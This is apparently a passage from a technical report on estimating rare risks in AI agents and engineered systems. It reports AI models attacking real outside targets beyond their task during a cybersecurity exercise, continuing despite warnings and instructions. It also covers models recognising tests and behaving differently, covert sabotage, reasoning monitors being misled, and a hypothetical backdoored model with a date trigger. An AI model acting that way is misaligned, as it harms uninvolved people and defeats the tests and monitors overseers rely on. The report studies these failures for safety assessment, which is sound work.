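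If no observer can tell staged records from real ones better than chance, δ is zero. For δ to be at most 0.005, the best observer must be right no more than 50.25% of the time. If the best observer is right 95% of the time, δ could be as high as 0.9. That is a worst case, because the observer might rely on a clue, such as a date in the log, that doesn't affect the agent. The formula is also hard to apply, because testers can measure only the observers they have tried, and a better one may exist. If the scenario has never occurred, they have no real records to compare with the staged ones.

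The formula depends on whether the agent can tell real losses from staged ones, not on whether it suspects a test. If the utility stages 300 feed losses for every real one, a well-informed agent should suspect a test every time, including when the loss is real. As long as it cannot tell the two apart, it will behave the same way in both, and the tests remain good evidence.

### Rebuilding fatal crashes

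Driving is well suited to staging because police have recorded many real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used such records to test the software of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. They reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before impact in 72 of the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one of the original drivers with Waymo's software.

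In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected manoeuvre had started the crash, and no collision followed. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the collision in 82% of these and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck it from behind, much as in the original crash.

Only the 39 simulations are direct evidence about a conditional risk, namely the risk when another road user makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The other 52 mainly show that the software would not have created the danger itself.

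The premises are not equally certain here. Driving software has no obvious reason to behave differently because a crash is simulated. It is less certain that the simulated crashes share the relevant features of the real ones, because the reconstructions relied on police reports, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that a single simulation of each case does not capture how the software's performance might vary. A slightly later reaction or a wetter road could change the result.

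The weakest point is the mix of scenarios, because every crash in the set is one that human drivers failed to avoid. The set therefore contains no situation that people handle easily and the software handles badly, such as an unusual road layout that makes it stop in the path of a lorry. Even a perfect score in all 91 simulations would not have put an upper limit on the risk from such situations.

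Waymo's later road record provides a partial check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% interval, 39% to 99%).

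These results agree with the simulations in direction, but they measure something different: crashes per mile, which combines how often a car gets into danger with how well it gets out. They are also weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about half a death over that distance, and a record with none would have been likely even if the software were no better than they are.

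### When the system can recognise a test

An AI model may act differently if it notices that its surroundings look artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, from simulation awareness, in which it recognises that the systems around it are not real. Evaluation awareness can make a test understate the risk, because a model that realises evaluators are checking its conduct may behave unusually well. If the model instead thinks its targets are fictional, it may see no reason for restraint, and the test can overstate the risk.

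The effect is hard to measure from a model's own remarks, partly because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It committed covert sabotage in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues consider this weak evidence either way.

Suppose the grid agent recognises 60% of staged feed losses as tests and always stops when it does. Only about 120 of its 299 clean results are then informative about a real loss, and the bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.025. This calculation assumes that the testers know which results to exclude and that the agent recognises difficult losses as often as easy ones.

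More realistic staging can reduce how often models consider that they are being tested, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in tests of three Anthropic models. But when the stakes are grave, testers should not make a scenario fully realistic. To find out for certain whether an agent would injure people if it controlled a real power grid, someone would have to give it a real grid and let any injuries happen. Testers therefore have to leave out the real consequences, which may be the feature that matters most.

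### An incident with real targets

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise that unintentionally involved real targets. The AI agents had internet access, and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which completed 43 of the 122 runs. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

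Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. This rate is conditional on an unusual scenario in which a model has a difficult hacking task, an open connection and fewer safeguards than the public versions, so it does not apply to ordinary use.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute could not at first say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated in its reasoning. If that belief explained its behaviour, the same model might be safe wherever it knew that people were real.

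Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation with replays. They took the most serious run and stopped it just before a harmful step, at a point where the model would continue from a written summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied all the responses, so the model could not affect anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

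The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When asked separately, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task once it had been given about four clarifications. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

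As in any simulation, the model could have noticed that the responses in the replays were artificial. The replays are still strong evidence against the idea that a single mistaken belief caused the behaviour and that correcting it would have been enough. An assessor could not justify a low h for "the agent knows that its target is real" by citing the model's statements that the target was simulated.

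Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 about an earlier incident with the same model. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs.

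Replays can also show how little a single safe outcome proves. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued attacking most of the time, which suggests that its stopping in the original run was partly luck.

### Better models or better test-takers

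To find out whether the July incident was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran each of eight models through them two to five times. The table shows the share of runs in which a model attempted an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted an attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
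|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
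| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so its rate could be higher in a real scenario with fewer obstacles than the staged ones. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because three-quarters of its runs were cut off by a length limit.

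If Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were independent, they would give an upper bound of 1%. But they consist of three runs in each of 100 scenarios, so a cautious assessor might count only 100 instances, which gives an upper bound of 3%. Both figures bound t. Bounding h also requires a δ, whose size depends on why the newer Anthropic models did better than Mythos 5.

One explanation is better training. Anthropic thinks that changes to its training made its newer models less inclined to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue a task. It reports that this bias has generally declined across its released models, and it found that adding more training on good conduct reduced the bias in a held-out evaluation. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

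The other explanation is that the newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of the simulated runs, but identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in the replays this awareness generally led models not to attack, and say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

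Both explanations may be partly right. The training experiment is the best evidence for the first, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the bias fall. But Anthropic measured the bias in another test, so the result does not rule out the second. The difference matters a lot for a safety claim. If awareness accounted for the whole fall from 60% to 0%, Opus 5.5 might attack as often as Mythos 5 in a real situation that did not look like a test, which would make δ 0.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

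Simulation awareness can also make test results overstate the harm a model would do in deployment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. Similarly, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after saying that their surroundings were simulated.

That is less reassuring because models can mistake a real scenario for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. If a model made this mistake 0.76% of the time and caused harm in 30% of those cases, the mistake would contribute about 0.002 to h. It could be more common in a rare scenario, because an event that almost never happens in real work may look like something a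 tester invented. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

Someone also has to notice what happens in a staged test. Anthropic's other incidents took place in cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this until additional monitoring revealed it in July 2026. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

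Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. This search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

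Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. UK AISI also searched its archive, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

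Before July 2026, an assessor could have truthfully written that no Anthropic model had ever been seen attacking an outside organisation during a test. But that was true only because no one had looked. Both the scenario and the harm had already occurred. The lack of an observed case is evidence of a low h only if someone would have recognised both the scenario and the harm.

The larger search is much better evidence, though it does not show how often harm occurs when the scenario arises. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but the scenario had little chance to arise in most tests unrelated to cybersecurity. To estimate h, Anthropic would have to divide the number of harmful runs by the number of cybersecurity exercises with an unnoticed open connection.

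Finding all four known incidents is also a limited check on the search. A method with a 47% chance of spotting each incident would find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic already knew about these four, so they may have been easier to find than an unknown one. The most worrying omissions would be cases in which the model's account sounds innocent. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A developer could estimate how often the search misses such cases by planting realistic records of harmful runs, some with innocent-sounding explanations, and counting how many it finds.

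## Sampling and extrapolating towards rare conditions

In a staged test, someone has to choose the conditions of the feed loss, such as the strength of the storm and which lines are already down. A computer model of the weather and the network could draw these conditions at random with realistic frequencies, but it would produce a storm that cuts the feed only once in a million runs. Engineers therefore steer the model towards the rare event and correct the results for the steering, or measure what happens in milder conditions and extrapolate.

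### Rare scenarios and rare failures

Harm can be rare because the scenario is rare, or because the agent rarely fails in a common scenario. For the grid agent, storms that cut the feed are rare, while good weather with a working feed is common but rarely leads to harm. In the first section's table, the common scenario adds ten times as much to total risk as the rare one.

Language models add their own randomness because they usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from weighted options. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe answer 99,999 times and a harmful one once. If the scenario is that exact prompt, h is the probability of a harmful answer. If evaluators also draw the prompts at random, they estimate an average over many scenarios, and a scenario as rare as S hardly affects that average.

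| Method | What it would estimate for the grid agent |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | q, h or P(H and S), depending on which events the analyst makes more common |
| Subset simulation | q, while also producing a sample of feed losses from which to estimate h |
| Fragility curve | h at each level of severity |
| Extreme value forecast | The highest h among many situations of one kind |
| Deployment simulation | The rate of harm in ordinary use |

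### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst makes the rare event common in the simulation and gives each simulated run a weight to compensate. If a run x has probability p(x) in reality and r(x) in the simulation, its weight is

w(x) = p(x) / r(x)

After n simulated runs, the estimate is

P(H and S) ≈ (1/n) × (sum of w(x) over the runs in S that end in harm)

Suppose the utility simulates 1,000 runs and cuts the feed in half of them, rather than in one in a million. Each run with a feed loss then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. If five of the 500 losses end in harm, the estimate of P(H and S) is 5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, which is 10⁻⁸. Dividing by q gives an h of 0.01. Without steering, the utility would need about 500 million simulated runs to expect five harmful losses. The 95% interval for h is still wide, from about 0.003 to 0.023, because it rests on only five harmful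 losses.

Weights can also correct the mix of cases within the scenario, but they work badly for cases that the simulation almost never produces. Suppose that 10% of real feed losses also cut the phone line to the operator, and that the agent always causes harm when this happens. If the simulation cuts the phone line in only 1 of 10,000 losses, each such loss has to count 1,000 times. The estimates of h are then right on average, but each one is badly wrong. In 500 simulated losses, there is a 95% chance that the phone line never fails, which makes the estimate too low by 0.1. If it does fail, each failure adds 1,000/500, or 2, to the estimate, although h can't be above 1.

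### Subset simulation

Importance sampling works well only if the analyst knows in advance how to bring about the rare event. Subset simulation approaches the event in stages, using a score for how close each simulated case comes to it. For the feed, the score might be the wind load on the mast that carries the signal, as a fraction of the load that would bring it down.

1. Draw 1,000 weather conditions at random from the weather model and calculate the score for each.
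2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which random weather exceeds with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to the conditions kept, until there are 1,000 above the threshold. A standard acceptance rule keeps them as varied as real weather above that threshold would be.
4. Keep the top 100 of these to set the next threshold, and repeat until the mast falls.

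If F₁ means that the score exceeds the first threshold, F₂ that it exceeds the second, and so on up to F₆, at which the mast falls, then

P(S) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

The utility needs 5,500 conditions to obtain 100 in which the mast falls, with 1,000 for the first stage and 900 new ones for each of the other five. Direct simulation would need about 100 million.

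These 100 conditions are a sample from inside the scenario, with mild and severe storms in roughly the same proportions as in real feed losses. After one more round of small changes, the utility has 1,000 simulated losses in which to run the agent. If nine end in harm, h is about 0.009, and this estimate does not use the figure for q. It is less precise than an estimate from 1,000 independent losses would be, because many of the conditions are altered copies of the same few storms.

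The choice of score can bias both estimates. Suppose half of all feed losses happen when heavy rain floods a cable duct in light wind. If the score measures only wind load, the utility would discard these conditions in the first few stages, underestimate q by half, and have no flooded ducts in its sample. If the agent causes harm in 20% of floods, the true h is about 0.1, but the utility would still estimate 0.009.

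### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Importance sampling on a language model requires a version of the model that misbehaves more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make one by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals in a chosen direction. They draw answers from this unsafe version and weight each by how much more or less likely the original model would have been to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 answers drawn from the original model would have about a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

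*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read, by steering sampling towards such text in small steps. A program cuts a story off at a random point, has the model finish it differently, and tends to keep the new version if it is harder to read. The researchers repeated this with ten increasingly strong preferences for difficult text and combined the results with weights. With about as much generated text as 4.2 million ordinary samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than those samples could reveal. Some of the rarest estimates changed by almost 100% when the runs were twice as long, so they are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

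In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They start many answers in parallel, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, they sort the unfinished answers into groups, copy answers in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the combined share of the harmful answers. It is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping.

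In one test, a small model continued a story about a girl who finds a large cabinet. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a toxic continuation at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million ordinary samples. They then ran their method 40 times for each way of grouping, with 14,336 samples per run.

| How the unfinished stories were grouped | Average estimate | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
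| By the toxicity of the text so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
| By the model's internal signals at first, then by toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |

Toxicity alone is a poor guide early on, because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is heading. The best grouping mainly helps by avoiding estimates of zero, which ordinary sampling with the same budget would give about 84% of the time. It improves precision less. Individual estimates still typically varied by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the probability itself, and ordinary sampling would need only about twice as many samples to match that.

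Weighted ensemble sampling also gives more accurate estimates when evaluators change their definition of harm after sampling. On another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more continuations counted as toxic. Their own method's estimates were within 1% to 14% of the new reference value. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because the steered model had mostly produced the kind of text that the original definition covered.

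### Rare answers to random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem that several of the 2026 methods build on. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a small model output one particular token, given that the model always outputs its most probable next token. One approach was importance sampling, which searches for prompts that trigger the token. The other was activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and estimates the tail from it. Both worked better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling worked best.

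*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to whole answers. Its method, RARETRAP, needs no access to the tested model's internals. It converts 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. In the main experiments, the score is the length of the answer, and the rare event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. With the same surrogate, the probability of such an answer ranged from 0.004 for Qwen3-14B to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, 3,700 prompts were enough to estimate a probability of about 0.0003.

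These figures depend on the prompts as well as the model. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 overran on 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. Similarly, if the grid agent's simulation uses the wrong weather distribution, it can give a precise estimate of q that does not apply to the real climate.

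In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from labelled examples of failures and successes. It measures how close a new case is to known failures in a neural network's internal signals. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the true misclassification rate was about 0.0040. SCARCE estimated 0.0040, while subset simulation with a conventional score estimated 0.0096.

Wang and colleagues also applied SCARCE to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. When the researchers switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error rose to about 42%. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack reduced it to 2.9%.

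The jailbreaks in this test were rare only because the researchers assumed that few users are attackers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000. Here q is the share of attackers, which someone has to supply, and h is the success rate, which researchers could estimate from a few hundred ordinary attacks.

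Wang and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. They have no similar guarantee against underestimates, which would be more dangerous in a safety case.

### Comparing the estimators

Wu and Hilton's main measure of error becomes infinite when a method estimates zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no one would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

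Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's test problems, where the true probabilities are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They added a new method that moves through the model's internal signals in stages, as subset simulation does. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was best on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation was better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero.

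The choice of estimator therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A regulator may prefer one that tends to overestimate, while a developer deciding which of many alarms to investigate may not. The reference values become unreliable for the rarest tokens. For a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion random prompts produce only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

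### Fragility curves

Earthquake engineers use a fragility curve to estimate the probability that a piece of equipment fails at each level of ground motion. They often cannot wait for the earthquake of interest or simulate everything that might happen in it, so they base the curve on shaking-table tests, structural calculations and equipment that has been through real earthquakes, many of which were weaker.

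A common form of the curve has three settings. The median capacity A is the ground acceleration at which the equipment is as likely to fail as to survive. The randomness β_R describes how much the outcome varies between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration, for example because they shake at different frequencies. The uncertainty β_U describes how unsure the engineers are about A. At acceleration a, the probability of failure is

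P(failure given a) = Φ((ln(a/A) + z × β_U) / β_R)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting z to 0 gives the engineers' central estimate, and setting it to 1.645 gives a figure that they are 95% confident is not too low.

Suppose the rack that holds the grid's communications equipment has a median capacity of 1 g (the acceleration of gravity), with β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35. At 0.5 g, the central estimate of the probability of failure is 0.003, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.32. Averaging over the uncertainty gives 0.05, so a safety case based only on the central estimate would leave out most of the risk. Better tests of the rack could reduce β_U, but more earthquake records would not reduce β_R.

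Engineers often summarise the curve by the acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most 5%, which is about 0.37 g for this rack. "If the ground acceleration is 0.37 g, the rack fails in at most 5% of cases, with 95% confidence" is a conditional safety claim with its uncertainty stated separately. To calculate total risk, engineers combine the curve with an estimate of how often each acceleration occurs.

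The weak point is the assumed shape of the curve. If most of the evidence comes from below 0.3 g, the figure at 0.5 g depends on the same formula still applying there. The formula would fail if the rack were bolted to a wall that collapses at 0.45 g.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is how often the model would produce a given harmful output if asked the same thing repeatedly. Each query is in effect a scenario with its own h. A model that has refused 100 different queries may still have a small probability of answering each of them, and those probabilities are more informative than the refusals.

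The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the line implies that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.002) for one query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (0.017) for one in 100,000.

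Jones and colleagues tested this on queries designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, was too low in 72%.

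In a second set of tests, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

The longest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries but have not tested it at that scale. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when it fails.

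A forecast from ordinary requests to the grid agent would give no useful information about storms. The utility could instead write 1,000 varied descriptions of feed losses and use them to forecast the highest h among 100,000 such descriptions. If the 1,000 were representative of real feed losses, the forecast would show whether a few kinds of loss might be very dangerous even when the average h is low.

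### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI forecasts ordinary misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an older model, remove the last answer from each and have an unreleased model replace it. Another model then counts the new answers that contain any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

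OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

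A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. Replaying was more useful when behaviour changed, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replaying needs no score and no assumption about the shape of a tail, and the conversations come from real use. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional test runs as tests. But ordinary sampling finds only fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it cannot be used for a scenario as rare as S.

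Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling. This would help with scenarios that are rare in the old conversations, but not with scenarios that depend on a tool the old model didn't have, because no old conversation would contain them.

### When a threshold defeats the extrapolation

Extrapolation assumes that whatever causes failure in extreme conditions is already at work in milder ones. This assumption fails in one case in the results from Eshra and colleagues. When they gave Nemotron Nano 9B v2 prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, one answer in ten was longer than 637 tokens, and one in a hundred was longer than 1,267. So the length roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in rarity. If this pattern had continued, about one answer in a million would have reached 20,000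 tokens, after four more doublings.

The measured probability was nearly 1 in 100, almost 10,000 times higher. About 93% of the answers that passed 1,267 tokens went on to 20,000, probably because the model had become stuck and could not finish. Eshra and colleagues describe models that detect that they are repeating themselves but continue. Subset simulation gave the right estimate because it sampled answers that went beyond 1,267 tokens. A team that had tried only 100 prompts would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no answer of 20,000 tokens, and could have trusted the smooth pattern.

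Dorman and colleagues also found that the hardest text to read in their rare stories was often one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model assigned this text a fairly high probability, even though it was unlike anything in the training data. Someone who extrapolated from the moderately difficult stories would have expected long words and long sentences instead.

The utility could make the same mistake with the age of the agent's readings. Suppose the agent causes harm in 0.1% of tests with readings 5 minutes old, 0.2% at 10 minutes and 0.4% at 20 minutes. Extrapolating this trend gives 0.8% at 40 minutes. But if the software deletes readings after 30 minutes, and the agent takes the blanks to mean that no power is flowing, it might cause harm half the time. An engineer who read the software's code would find the 30-minute rule and could test the agent with readings younger and older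 than that.

A trained neural network may have no such rule to read. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts from 2026 would almost never trigger the failure, and the model's answers need not get worse as 2032 approached, so there might be no trend to extrapolate. For such cases, Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than those that observe only its answers. The estimators that he and Wu tested, and the one that Parulekar and Liu added, have so far worked only for a single output token on models with one to four layers.

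## Chains of conditional estimates and expert judgement

Extrapolation fails when milder conditions show no trend, or when harm requires several unrelated things to go wrong in turn. An assessor can then divide the path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each from the available evidence. Some steps may be common even if no one has seen the whole sequence.

### Event trees

Nuclear engineers draw such paths as event trees. The NRC's *Event tree* defines a tree as starting with an initiating event that challenges the plant, such as a loss of outside power. The tree then branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage.

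For the grid agent, the initiating event is a storm that cuts the feed. The first section assumed that the agent causes harm in 8% of feed losses that leave old readings on the screen. A tree can split that 8% into two steps. The agent orders dangerous switching in 40% of such losses, and the protective relays fail to block the order in 20% of those cases.

| Screen | Agent | Relays | Result | Probability given a feed loss |
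|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old readings (0.1) | Dangerous order (0.4) | Fail (0.2) | Harm | 0.008 |
| Old readings (0.1) | Dangerous order (0.4) | Block it (0.8) | Near miss | 0.032 |
| Old readings (0.1) | Stops (0.6) | Not needed | Safe | 0.06 |
| Blank (0.9) | Any | Any | Harm (0.001) | 0.0009 |
| Blank (0.9) | Any | Any | Safe (0.999) | 0.8991 |

The probabilities of the two harmful paths add up to an h of about 0.009. The utility may never have seen a harmful feed loss, but it can study every step. It can check how often the screen keeps old readings during maintenance outages, use a simulator to see what the agent then orders, and have technicians send dangerous orders to the relays on a test bench. On the path with old readings, near misses are four times as common as harm, so the utility will probably see a near miss first.

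A tree covers only the paths someone has drawn. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps pathways for six kinds of AI risk and notes that AI risk modelers put less emphasis on numbers. Chin also warns that in complex systems with feedback loops, minor failures can combine in ways that a simple sequence does not capture.

### The chain rule

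The probability of a whole path comes from the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C after a feed loss,

P(A and B and C given S) = P(A given S) × P(B given S and A) × P(C given S and A and B)

Each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the relays block 999 of 1,000 dangerous orders in routine tests. An analyst who uses 0.001 for the last step gets 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.00004, which is 200 times too low. The relays rely partly on the same readings as the agent, so they fail far more often when those readings are out of date.

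The analyst could make the same mistake with the agent, which gives dangerous orders in about 4% of all feed losses but in 40% of those with old readings. If the analyst also uses 4%, the result is 0.000004, which is 2,000 times too low. To get the right figures, the technicians have to test the relays with old readings.

### Scoring near misses

The NRC also uses its risk models to work out how close real incidents came to disaster. It began doing this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

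The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an initiating event occurred, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures. If equipment was faulty but no initiating event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An incident generally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least 1 in a million. The NRC reports results of 1 in 1,000 or more to Congress.

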